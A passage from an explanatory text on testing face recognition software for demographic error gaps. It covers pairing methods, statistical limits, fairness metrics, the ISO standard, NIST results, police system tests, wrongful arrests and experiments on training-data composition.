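The problem is worse if 90% of the people, not the pairs, belong to group A. With 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, the tester can form 404,550 pairs within group A but only 4,950 within group B. Group B supplies 1.2% of these pairs, and the pooled rate falls to 1.1 in 10,000.

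### Why the two people in a pair should be alike

Testers used to pair different people at random, a habit that Grother and colleagues think came from fingerprint testing. The fine details of fingerprints seem to owe little to genes, so two people of the same sex and ancestry are not much more likely to match. With faces, though, a random pair may be a young woman and an old man, whom almost any program can tell apart. Someone trying to use a stolen passport would choose one from a person of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

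Grother and colleagues measured the effect by comparing about 442,000 photographs with a similar number of photographs of other people, born in 24 countries. When they matched the pairs on country, sex and age, the false match rate rose more than tenfold in every country. An owner who sets the threshold using random pairs will therefore set it too low. Using matched pairs leads to a higher threshold, but also to more false non-matches.

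Random pairing can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose again that 90% of the people are in group A and the rest are in group B, and that the program never confuses members of different groups. Someone in group A gets a partner from the same group 90% of the time, so the measured false match rate is 0.9 in 10,000. Someone in group B gets a partner from the same group only 10% of the time, so the measured rate is 1 in 10,000. The tenfold gap almost disappears, although the program is the same.

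A system that searches a gallery compares each probe with people from every group, so matched pairs are not enough to test it. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a formula for the expected number of false matches in a search, for programs that compare the probe with each gallery member separately. The formula multiplies the number of gallery members in each group by the false match rate between that group and the probe's group, then adds up the results.

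| Gallery | Expected false matches, probe from A | Expected false matches, probe from B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from A, 100 from B | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 from A, 500 from B | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The table keeps the assumption that A and B are never confused. The two groups appear to face nearly equal risks with the first gallery, but the risk for B is ten times as high with the second, so results from one gallery do not carry over to another. The assumption is also unrealistic for real software, since NIST found appreciable false match rates between males and females aged 12 to 20. Tests of a search system should measure errors between groups as well as within them.

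### How much a small group can show

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n people all pass is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a program makes no errors on n people, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This limit is about 2.5% for FERET's 121 African-Americans and 0.4% for its 720 white people, so perfect scores on both groups don't show that a program works equally well for them.

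A measured gap may also be due to chance. Suppose the program fails on 3 of the 121 people and 7 of the 720, or 2.5% and 1.0%. If the true rates were equal, at least three of the ten failures would fall in the smaller group about one time in six. This result gives some reason to suspect a gap, but the tester needs more people to establish one.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between failure rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level:

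People per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A small dataset can reveal a very large gap in error rates between groups but can't rule out a moderate one. Detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 people in each group, while detecting one between 1% and 10% takes about 100.

Testing many groups creates another problem, because some will look good or bad by luck. If ten groups of 300 people all have a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 58% chance that at least one will show a rate of 2% or more, and a 40% chance that at least one will show no failures. A tester who singles out the best and worst groups will often find a large gap even when the true rates are the same.

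These calculations do not work for false matches, because the pairs are not independent and one person with a common-looking face can cause many errors. A better method is to resample people instead of pairs. The tester draws a new set of people at random from the group, allowing repeats, and recalculates the false match rate from their pairs, leaving out pairs that match a person with themselves. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate range for the rate. If the test found no false matches, every repetition will also give zero, so this method cannot replace a larger sample.

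### Reducing the gaps to one number

A test of 50 groups produces 50 values for each error rate, and buyers comparing programs want fewer numbers. In 2022 NIST published a draft report, IR 8429, on ways to summarise the differences between groups, and asked for comments (Biometric Update, *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*). NIST's public table uses five measures.

Different measures of the gap between groups can rank different systems as fairer. For example, system X might produce 1, 10, 10 and 10 false matches per 100,000 comparisons in four groups, and system Y might produce 2, 2, 2 and 10. For every measure, a lower value means a smaller gap. The geometric mean of four rates is the fourth root of their product.

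| Measure | Calculation | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | Highest rate ÷ lowest rate | 10 | 5 |
| Worst to average | Highest rate ÷ ordinary average | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst to geometric mean | Highest rate ÷ geometric mean | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Logarithmic spread | Average size of log₁₀(rate ÷ geometric mean), ignoring minus signs | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Gini coefficient | Average difference between two groups ÷ (2 × ordinary average) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

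System Y is fairer by the worst-to-best ratio and system X by the Gini coefficient. X is much more accurate for one group than for the rest, while Y is much less accurate for one group than for the rest. The worst-to-best ratio does not show which of these patterns a system has. A buyer who relied on the Gini coefficient would choose X, although X makes at least as many false matches as Y in the worst group and, if the groups are the same size, nearly twice as many overall.

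Every measure has problems when a group has no errors. A ratio that divides by the lowest error rate is undefined if that rate is zero, and a single zero also makes the geometric mean zero. The Gini coefficient can still be calculated, but only by using zero as the group's true error rate, even if the group has just 25 people and had no errors by luck.

*Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) warns that testers can also shrink a measured gap by changing the groups. In its example, three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Merging the first two gives 10 and 10, and the coefficient drops to zero. The example uses error counts, but merging can also hide a gap in rates. If two equally large groups have failure rates of 1% and 3%, and a third group has a rate of 2%, merging the first two makes both remaining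 rates 2%. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend that testers report how they defined the groups and how many people were in each.

Some measures go further and combine false matches with false non-matches. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, gives a score of 1 to a system with no gaps:

Score = 1 − [α × largest gap in false match rate + (1 − α) × largest gap in false non-match rate]

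The tester chooses the weight α, between 0 and 1, according to how much false matches matter. Howard and colleagues tried the formula on NIST's results for 126 programs and found that false matches barely affect the score unless α is above 0.99, because false match rates are so much smaller than false non-match rates. Suppose that groups A and B have false non-match rates of 1% and 3%. With equal weights, the score is 0.990 if their false match rates are the same, and the tenfold gap in false match rates from the earlier example lowers it only to 0.98955.

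NIST's scientists proposed dividing the highest group's rate by the lowest for each type of error, then multiplying the two ratios. This avoids this problem but can't be calculated when a group has no errors. Howard and colleagues instead took a weighted average of the Gini coefficients for the two error rates. Their measure works with zeros and stays between 0 and 1, but a single number doesn't show which error rate differs between groups.

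A system can have equal error rates across groups and still be useless. A program that never declares a match, for example, has no false matches and a 100% false non-match rate for every group. Howard and colleagues suggest plotting each program's overall false non-match rate against its combined Gini score, and discarding any program that another beats on both. Only 9 of the 126 programs remained. The most accurate of them missed 0.22% of true matches and had a combined score of 0.54, while another missed 0.38% and scored 0.37. A buyer choosing between them has to decide whether the smaller gap between groups is worth the extra errors.

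### The international standard

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in October 2024, is the international standard for testing how biometric systems perform across demographic groups. It applies to face recognition and to other biometrics such as fingerprints, but not to software that estimates gender or age. Under the rules that ISO (2024) sets out, testers must write a plan before the test that states:

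- the groups and error rates they will examine
- how they will obtain the demographic labels
- the size of gap they want to be able to detect
- how many people they need, and why

Deciding these things in advance makes it harder to search through dozens of groups afterwards and report only the convenient ones.

For comparisons of more than two groups, the standard covers the worst-to-geometric-mean ratio and the Gini coefficient, both of which NIST describes as mandatory. Vemury and Howard, who took part in the drafting, reported in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (2022) that the draft had deprecated measures combining the two kinds of error. The published version discusses combined measures only in a non-binding annex. Vemury and Howard also listed groups with no errors as an unsolved problem for the geometric mean.

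ISO recommends collecting demographic labels at the same time as the photographs, rather than inferring them from the faces. A distorting lens, for example, could change both the label someone infers from a photograph and the similarity score, creating a false link between the two. PAL's labels follow this advice, but FERET's do not. Testers who cannot get independent labels must document how the photographs might have affected the labels they use.

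The standard sets no limit on the gap between groups, leaving that to regulators and buyers. A company can therefore follow it correctly and still report a hundredfold gap. It also gives no guidance on finding the cause of a gap. ISO's catalogue already lists the standard as due for revision.

### Separate thresholds for each group

If a program has a higher false match rate for group B, the owner can raise the threshold for everyone or only for group B. The invented figures below show what each choice might do.

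| Threshold | A: false matches | A: false non-matches | B: false matches | B: false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, for everyone | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Higher for everyone | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| Higher for B only | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

Raising the threshold for everyone lowers group B's false match rate to 1 in 10,000, but the system then rejects twice as many legitimate users from both groups. Grother and colleagues note that the system's owner may reasonably tolerate the original gap between the groups if the affected people seldom use the system, such as elderly people at a nightclub.

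Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology suggested giving each group its own threshold. In the example, this equalises the false match rates and avoids the extra rejections for group A. Group B is no worse off than it would be if the threshold were raised for everyone.

The proposal is much less attractive in practice, and Grother and colleagues reject it. The system needs each person's group before it can make a decision. A passport gate could read a traveller's sex and date of birth from the passport, but passports do not normally record race. If software estimated race from the face, any member of group B it misclassified as group A would get the lower threshold and the old false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Broad groups also contain people with quite different error rates, so a single threshold for "Asian" travellers would suit some of them badly.

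Separate thresholds also raise a moral and legal objection. The gate would reject legitimate travellers from group B twice as often as those from group A because its owner had deliberately set a stricter test for them. ISO calls handling people differently by demographic group "differential treatment", and it may be unlawful where the law forbids racial discrimination. Nor do separate thresholds make the software better at telling members of group B apart, since they reduce false matches only by increasing false non-matches.

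Many researchers nevertheless set a separate threshold for each group when they test software that will run with only one. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, call the resulting picture of fairness "overly optimistic". They included such results only for comparison with earlier work. In the example, a tester who adjusted the threshold for each group would report a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for both. When the software ran with the original single threshold, the rate for group B would be 1 in 1,000.

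## What tests of accuracy across groups have found

One of the first large tests of face recognition by demographic group used a separate threshold for each group, which makes its results easy to misread. In *Face Recognition Performance* (2012), Klare, Burge and colleagues tested three commercial programs and three research programs on mugshots from the sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida. Most groups had about 8,000 people with two photographs each, but there were only 1,425 Hispanic people and 2,853 people aged 50 to 70.

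Within each group, the researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of pairs of different people matched falsely. They then measured the share of same-person pairs that each program accepted. The table shows results for the three products and the one research program that learned from training pictures.

| Group | Product A | Product B | Product C | Research program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 89.5% | 81.6% | 70.3% | 73.0% |
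| Men | 94.4% | 89.3% | 80.9% | 86.2% |
| Black | 88.7% | 81.3% | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| White | 94.4% | 89.0% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| Hispanic | 95.7% | 90.7% | 87.3% | 86.3% |
| Aged 18 to 30 | 91.7% | 86.1% | 76.5% | 81.5% |
| Aged 30 to 50 | 94.6% | 89.1% | 80.7% | 85.6% |
| Aged 50 to 70 | 94.4% | 87.5% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

All six programs were least accurate for women, for Black people and for people aged 18 to 30. Product A missed 10.5% of the women's pairs, nearly twice the 5.6% it missed for men. Klare and colleagues did not combine the attributes, so the results include no figures for groups such as young Black women.

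When each group has its own threshold, the group with more false matches gets a higher one, which hides the difference in false matches and can turn it into extra false non-matches. Grother and colleagues describe a later test that fits this explanation. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and elsewhere ran four programs on mugshots and found more false matches but fewer false non-matches for African Americans than for white people. The extra false non-matches in the earlier Florida mugshot results may therefore have come from a difference in false matches.

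### Gender classifiers and skin type

The most famous figures on bias in face software come from *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The study tested how accurately three commercial programs labelled faces as male or female. It did not test whether they could match two faces or identify anyone. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, whom the researchers sorted into lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and darker skin (types IV to VI). The programs mislabelled between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

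In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with newer versions of the three programs and with programs from two more companies. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Darker-skinned women mislabelled, first test | Darker-skinned women mislabelled, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
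| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three companies in the first study had all improved, while the two added in the second did about as badly as the others had at first. This suggests that bad publicity led the first three to act. Both tests used the same photographs, however, so the improvement might be smaller on other faces.

Amazon objected that the second study had tested gender classification instead of face recognition, and had used an outdated version of its software. It also said that police should use a 99% confidence threshold when matching faces. Buolamwini replied that Amazon also sold the gender classifier, so its errors mattered too, and dozens of AI researchers defended the study in an open letter. Amazon was right that the figures do not measure face recognition, but its advice on matching faces did not address the finding that its classifier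 mislabelled nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

### NIST's 2019 test of 189 programs

Grother and colleagues tested whether face recognition had comparable gaps by running 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government sources: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

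The mugshots used in NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) came from a collection of nearly 27 million pictures of 12.3 million people. About 65% of the people are white, 27% Black, 1.6% Asian and 0.6% American Indian. Counting pictures instead of people raises the Black share to 33%, because Black men have 2.9 pictures each on average and white men 2.1. Even the American Indian group contains about 74,000 people, so small shares are much less of a problem here than in FERET or PAL. But the categories are broad. "White" includes people of Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban origin, so the test could not measure a gap between Hispanic people and other white people.

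The main result was that false match rates differed far more between groups than false non-match rates did. The highest false match rate was often 10 times the lowest, and sometimes more than 100 times. The highest false non-match rate was usually less than 3 times the lowest.

| Attribute | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for Eastern Europeans | Very low in good photographs, but higher for people from Africa and the Caribbean in border pictures |
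| Race, in mugshots | Highest for American Indians, and raised for African Americans and Asians | Higher for Asians and American Indians, lowest for Black people |
| Sex | Two to five times as frequent for women, with most programs | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Highest for the oldest adults and youngest children | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

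A threefold gap between groups in false non-matches can be trivial or serious, depending on how accurate the program is. Programs missed from under 0.5% to over 10% of true matches. A gap between 0.5% and 1.5% affects few people, but a program that misses 5% of true matches in one group and 15% in another will reject many legitimate travellers. Choosing an accurate program therefore greatly reduces this problem.

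The quality of the photographs also matters. Black people had the lowest false non-match rate in mugshots, which police take with equipment standardised to work well across races. In border-crossing photographs, which are taken more hastily, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Grother and colleagues warn that the mugshot result may have nothing to do with race, because faces change with age and some groups may have had less time between photographs. Shorter gaps are plausible for Black men, who have more pictures each in the collection.

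### Programs with small or reversed gaps

Several programs from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces, so East Asian faces are not inherently harder to tell apart. Grother and colleagues note that a developer's location may indicate whose faces it used for training, though they did not see any training data or try to explain what caused the gaps.

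Some one-to-many programs, including ones from Idemia and NEC, had no measurable gap in false matches between demographic groups. NEC's was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested. A few others, including programs from Aware and Toshiba, also kept their false match rates steady across groups. In NIST's searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false matches were more frequent for African American women, but not with every program. In NIST's summary, reproduced in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race Age Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), the most equitable search programs were also among the most accurate.

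Search programs have an advantage over one-to-one software because they can compare the probe with a whole gallery. NIST describes how some developers adjust each score using the others. In its illustration, the best candidate's score rises from 9.81 to 10, while the runner-up's falls from 6.63 to 5.03. If a woman's photograph gets fairly high scores against thousands of strangers, the program can give a high score less weight for her than for someone else. One-to-one software has only two pictures, so it cannot make this adjustment unless its developers supply other faces for comparison.

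### Objections to the NIST results

Critics writing in *Tech Policy Press* argued that NIST's photographs are too good to represent everyday use. This objection is fair for the false non-match rates but weaker for the differences in false-match rates between groups, which NIST found even in well-lit, front-facing portraits. Poor pictures could make those differences larger or smaller, depending on the program.

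Very poor pictures can also produce false matches. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that got a high similarity score when compared with a larger picture of someone else. In another test, both kinds of error increased as the head turned away from the camera. Police who search with low-resolution security camera images therefore cannot rely on error rates from passport-style portraits.

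The Security Industry Association, an American trade group, objected that the error rates were too low to worry about. It pointed out that only four of 116 programs had a false match rate above 1% for any group in the mugshot tests (SIA, 2020). It cited one program with false match rates of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women.

NIST answers people who find such rates too small to matter by pointing out that the expected number of false matches grows with the size of the gallery searched. With this program, searching 10,000 Black women for a Black woman who was not among them would produce about ten false matches on average, while searching 10,000 Black men for a Black man who was not among them would produce two or three. The association's argument works for unlocking a phone, which few strangers try to do, but not for searching a large database.

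### Where the gaps stand now

NIST still tests new programs, and its December 2025 summary describes the leading ones as very accurate but generally uneven across groups. NIST now measures searches separately, using a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions. It sets each program's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return somebody. The summary uses three programs to show how much they differ.

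| Example | False alarms compared with Eastern European women | Share of searches with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| First program, East Asian women | About 200 times as many | About 40% |
| Second program, West African women | About 19 times as many | About 4% |
| Third program, worst group | At most 3 times as many | At most 0.6% |

Part of each gap comes from the gallery, which contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women but fewer than half as many West African women. Dividing by the number of people in each group gives a rough false match rate for a single comparison. By that measure, the first program is about 60 times as likely to confuse two East Asian women as two Eastern European women, and the second about 50 times as likely to confuse two West African women. The two programs therefore look far more alike than the table suggests. (The calculation ignores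 false matches between groups and doesn't work for programs that adjust scores across the gallery.)

The average false match rate for a large group can be much lower than the rate for some of its subgroups. NIST reports results for a program from the company Innovatrics at a threshold that produces one false match in about 33,000 comparisons overall. At that threshold, the rate was about one in 200 for pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under and about one in 72 for pairs of Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 450 times the overall rate.

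Face recognition software has become much better at recognising people. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its latest program made over 40% fewer errors in NIST's visa and border searches than the one it submitted in 2025. The company also places itself in the top tier for fairness in false matches, but a ranking does not measure the size of the remaining gap between groups.

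Better accuracy does not necessarily close the gap between groups. If a program misses fewer true matches, its owner can raise the threshold, giving up some of that improvement to get fewer false matches. These invented figures show the result for someone who is not in a gallery of 100,000 people from her own group.

| Program | False match rate, group A | False match rate, group B | False matches per search, A | False matches per search, B |
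|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| New, higher threshold | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Group B still has ten times the error rate of group A and gets most of the errors, but both groups have far fewer errors than before. Buyers need the ratio to see the disparity and the number of errors to see the improvement, along with the size of the gallery.

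False non-matches now depend heavily on how old the stored picture is, particularly for young people. In 2026 Grother presented results for a 2024 program from Clearview AI, based on 3.8 million searches of a gallery of 1.6 million people. After ten years, the program missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males who were young teenagers in their stored pictures. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, and it recognised males more easily than females except in the teenage years.

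### Language models that compare faces

People can also ask a general AI model whether two photographs show the same person. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine models that accept pictures and text. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to belong to the same person, and used the rating as a similarity score. One model gave only two different ratings, so the researchers dropped it.

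The tests used two collections: IJB-C, which has many pictures and video frames of each person, and Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has far fewer. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent. FaceLLM-8B, the only model trained specifically on faces, was the most accurate. Qwen2-VL-7B was the best general model on both collections.

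| Model and collection | African | Caucasian | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B, IJB-C | 4.7% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, IJB-C | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| FaceLLM-8B, RFW | 35.3% | 27.9% | 21.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, RFW | 39.6% | 34.6% | 24.4% | 34.1% |

On IJB-C, five of the eight remaining models had their highest error rate for Caucasian people, the reverse of the usual pattern. On RFW, all eight did worst on African faces. The RFW result is more convincing because RFW has 6,000 pairs for each group, while the IJB-C sample had only 670 African comparisons. If half of those were pairs of images of the same person, the difference of less than one percentage point between African and Caucasian people for FaceLLM-8B could easily be due to chance.

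These error rates have the same weakness as the Florida mugshot results, since each group has its own threshold. Öztürk and colleagues also measured false matches at a single threshold for all groups, and the gap between groups was wider. Their figures imply that FaceLLM-8B falsely matched about 13% of pairs of strangers in its best group on RFW and about 61% in its worst.

None of these models is accurate enough to check anyone's identity. At a false match rate of 0.1%, FaceLLM-8B recognised only 24% of same-person pairs on IJB-C, whereas the best product in the 2012 test recognised about 90% on mugshots, which are easier to match. The models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the results are weak evidence about the much larger commercial models now in use.

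### Tests of police systems

A police force cannot read its own error rates from NIST's tables, because its software version, photographs, gallery and threshold may all differ. The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test of the British custody-photograph system is more directly useful. At one of the lower threshold settings, the system wrongly returned somebody in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so nearly all the errors for Black people were in searches for women, which the combined figure does not show.

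The laboratory had a more reassuring result in 2023, when it tested the live system that London's Metropolitan Police use to scan crowds for people on a watchlist. At the force's usual threshold or higher, it found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, the system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. With so few errors to compare, the test could have missed a moderate gap. At lower thresholds, the system produced more false alerts for Black people than for other groups.

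A live scan also exposes many more innocent people to an error than a single search does. NIST notes that almost nobody who walks past a watchlist camera is on the list, so the harm from uneven false match rates falls on bystanders. At one error in 6,000, scanning 60,000 people would produce about ten false alerts. An officer can resolve some of these by checking the person's face or papers, but must first stop someone who has done nothing wrong.

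### Wrongful arrests in the United States

CBS News reported the latest count in June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests, though journalists and lawyers can count only the cases that come to light. Two of the earliest known cases were those of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. Newer cases have led to lawsuits against police forces and individual officers.

In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* (2026) reports that she spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026) reports that a man in Florida is suing several law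 enforcement agencies over another arrest.

A Kentucky case shows why it helps to separate the software's error from the investigator's. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face search returned him as a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his claim that the detective relied on the match alone, although department policy is to treat matches only as leads.

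In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He ruled that the US constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that the detective did not have automatic immunity at this stage. A court has yet to decide whether Osorio's account is right. If it is, the software made a false match, which led to an arrest because the detective did not check where Osorio had been.

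How much the software contributes to a misidentification depends on how police use it. Grother and colleagues point out that an investigative search with no threshold always returns candidates, so differences between groups in the program's false match rate don't affect how often it returns the wrong people. The program still determines who appears on the list, and the reviewer decides what happens to them.

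Police can also lower the threshold after a search. Grother gives an example based on Clearview AI's software in which a search at a threshold of 45 returns nobody. The investigator then lowers the threshold to 42 and gets two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. The second search makes it easy to forget the first result, which was a warning that the gallery might not contain the right person.

Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer only compares faces. A search picks out the people in the gallery who look most like the suspect, so the reviewer has to reject unusually good lookalikes. In 2015, David White and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from a passport database, and they made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage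 points better. Grother concludes that software is now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, but that people may be better at ruling someone out by spotting a small feature, such as a scar, that appears in only one picture. Evidence from outside the photographs, such as Osorio's whereabouts, is a much stronger check.

The documented wrongful arrests are not enough to calculate an error rate for each group. Higher false match rates for Black people could explain why most of those arrested are Black, but so could police searching for Black suspects more often, keeping more Black people in their galleries or investigating them less carefully after a match. To separate these causes, police forces would have to record the threshold, the candidates and what investigators did next for every search, not just for those that end in a lawsuit.

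## Testing whether a dataset's composition causes the accuracy gap

The usual explanation for an accuracy gap is that the training data included too few of a group's faces. If this were the whole cause, leaving a group out of training would raise that group's error rate, giving every group an equal share would close the gap, and a program never trained on faces would have no gap. Experiments strongly support the first prediction, but not the other two.

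### White faces were not the easiest in FERET

An early study found evidence against the idea that a dataset's composition causes the accuracy gap. Givens and colleagues (2003) used an eigenface program to compare two photographs of each of 1,072 FERET subjects, about two-thirds of them white. They measured the distance between each person's two sets of weights and treated a small distance as a sign that the face was easy to recognise. They then used an analysis of variance, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, to relate the distance to 11 factors, including race, sex, age, glasses, make-up and expression.

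Asian and African-American people had smaller distances than white people, so by this measure they were easier to recognise. People who wore glasses in both pictures were also easier to recognise, while people who changed their expression or closed their eyes in one picture were harder.

A skewed training set could produce this result by itself. If the eigenfaces leave out features that vary among African-Americans, they shrink the distance between any two pictures of African-Americans, including two of the same person. Givens and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with balanced training sets, and the result held.

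The distance between two pictures of one person can predict false non-matches, but not false matches, which depend on the distance between different people. Suppose a typical person in group A has a distance of 10 between her own pictures and 20 to the most similar stranger, while in group B these distances are 6 and 9. A program that accepts distances up to 8 misses the person from A and recognises the one from B. With a limit of 12, it recognises both but also matches the person from B to a stranger. A group whose faces are tightly clustered can therefore have fewer false non-matches and more false matches, the pattern NIST later found for Black people in mugshots.

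Givens and colleagues also checked that people with larger distances ranked lower in a search. But the gallery's composition affects ranks too. Suppose a white stranger has a 0.1% chance of looking closer to a white probe than the correct photograph does, the equivalent chance among African-Americans is 0.3%, and the program never confuses the two groups.

| Gallery | Strangers ranked above the right person, white probe | Strangers ranked above the right person, African-American probe |
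|---|---|---|
| FERET's mix, 720 white and 121 African-American people | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 121 people from each group | 0.12 | 0.36 |

African-Americans look easier to find in the first gallery because it contains fewer people similar to them, even though the program confuses any two of them three times as often. The FERET study is good evidence that a group's small share of the training faces need not lead to more missed matches, but it did not test false matches.

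### The other-race effect in software

Psychologists call people's greater accuracy with faces of their own race the other-race effect. Many attribute it to experience, so a program trained mostly on one race might show it too. In *Face recognition algorithms as models of the other-race effect*, Furl, Phillips and O'Toole (2002) found that programs that only summarised their training faces efficiently, as eigenfaces do, were more accurate on the race that was in the minority in training. The other-race effect appeared only when training also changed how the program compared faces, to bring out differences among those it knew. Modern networks are trained to tell people apart, so FERET's eigenface results may be a poor guide to them.

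In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) looked for this effect in software submitted to a 2006 US government test. They combined the scores of five programs from China, Japan and Korea to make an East Asian program, and those of eight programs from France, Germany and the United States to make a Western one. Both compared about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of Caucasian faces, all of people aged 18 to 35. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the East Asian program was more accurate on East Asian faces than on Caucasian ones, and the reverse was true of the Western program.

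A second experiment used only 80 pairs, chosen so that sex and age did not differ between the races, and measured accuracy across all thresholds. Both programs now did better on Caucasian faces, but the difference was far larger for the Western program. Twenty-six students who judged the same pairs also showed an other-race effect, though their accuracy changed less between the two sets of faces than the programs' did.

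The reversal in the first experiment is hard to explain if one race's faces are simply harder to recognise. It does not prove that the racial mix of the training data was responsible, because the researchers never saw the training sets. All the developers had probably used an earlier set of practice pictures, 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the East Asian developers had also trained on more East Asian faces, but those developers may instead have tuned their programs on local faces.

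East Asian faces also had an overall advantage in the first experiment. Phillips and colleagues note that this fits earlier work, including *How Features of the Human Face Affect Recognition* (Givens, Beveridge and colleagues, 2004), which compared three programs.

### Training on one group at a time

Besides testing commercial products on Florida mugshots, Klare and colleagues controlled the training set by training separate versions of their own program on faces of about 8,000 Black people, about 8,000 white people, or an equal mix of races. They also tested a program that needs no training because it uses local binary patterns, a fixed method of recording which pixels around each point are brighter than that point. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that each version accepted, with the threshold set separately for each group.

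| Training faces | Black | White | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (local binary patterns) | 65.3% | 70.5% | 5.2 |
| White only | 75.4% | 84.5% | 9.1 |
| Equal mix | 78.4% | 83.0% | 4.6 |
| Black only | 80.2% | 81.0% | 0.8 |

Replacing white-only training with an equal mix halved the gap, so the dataset's composition was clearly one cause. The remaining gap was about as large as the untrained program's, which suggests that something in the photographs or the faces also contributed. Training only on Black people almost closed the gap, partly by making the program worse for white people.

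The published figures for Hispanic people look wrong. The versions trained on a single race, including the one trained on Hispanic faces, accepted only about 60% of Hispanic pairs, compared with 86% for the mixed version and 74% for the untrained program. Klare and colleagues point to the small number of Hispanic training faces, but this cannot explain why the versions trained on Black or white people did just as badly.

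The composition of the training data made less difference to the gap between the sexes. The program accepted 69.0% of women's pairs after training on men, 71.5% after training on women and 73.0% after training on both. Even the version trained only on women accepted 85.0% of men's pairs.

### Equal racial shares in deep networks

Deep networks learn far more from their training pictures than these older programs did, so composition might matter more to them. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, trained the same network 16 times. Fifteen of the training sets used every possible combination of four groups of 7,000 people each. They tested each network on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) by having it decide whether two pictures showed the same person.

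| Group | Error rate, trained on all four groups | Error rate, trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| African | 5.2% | 17.0% |
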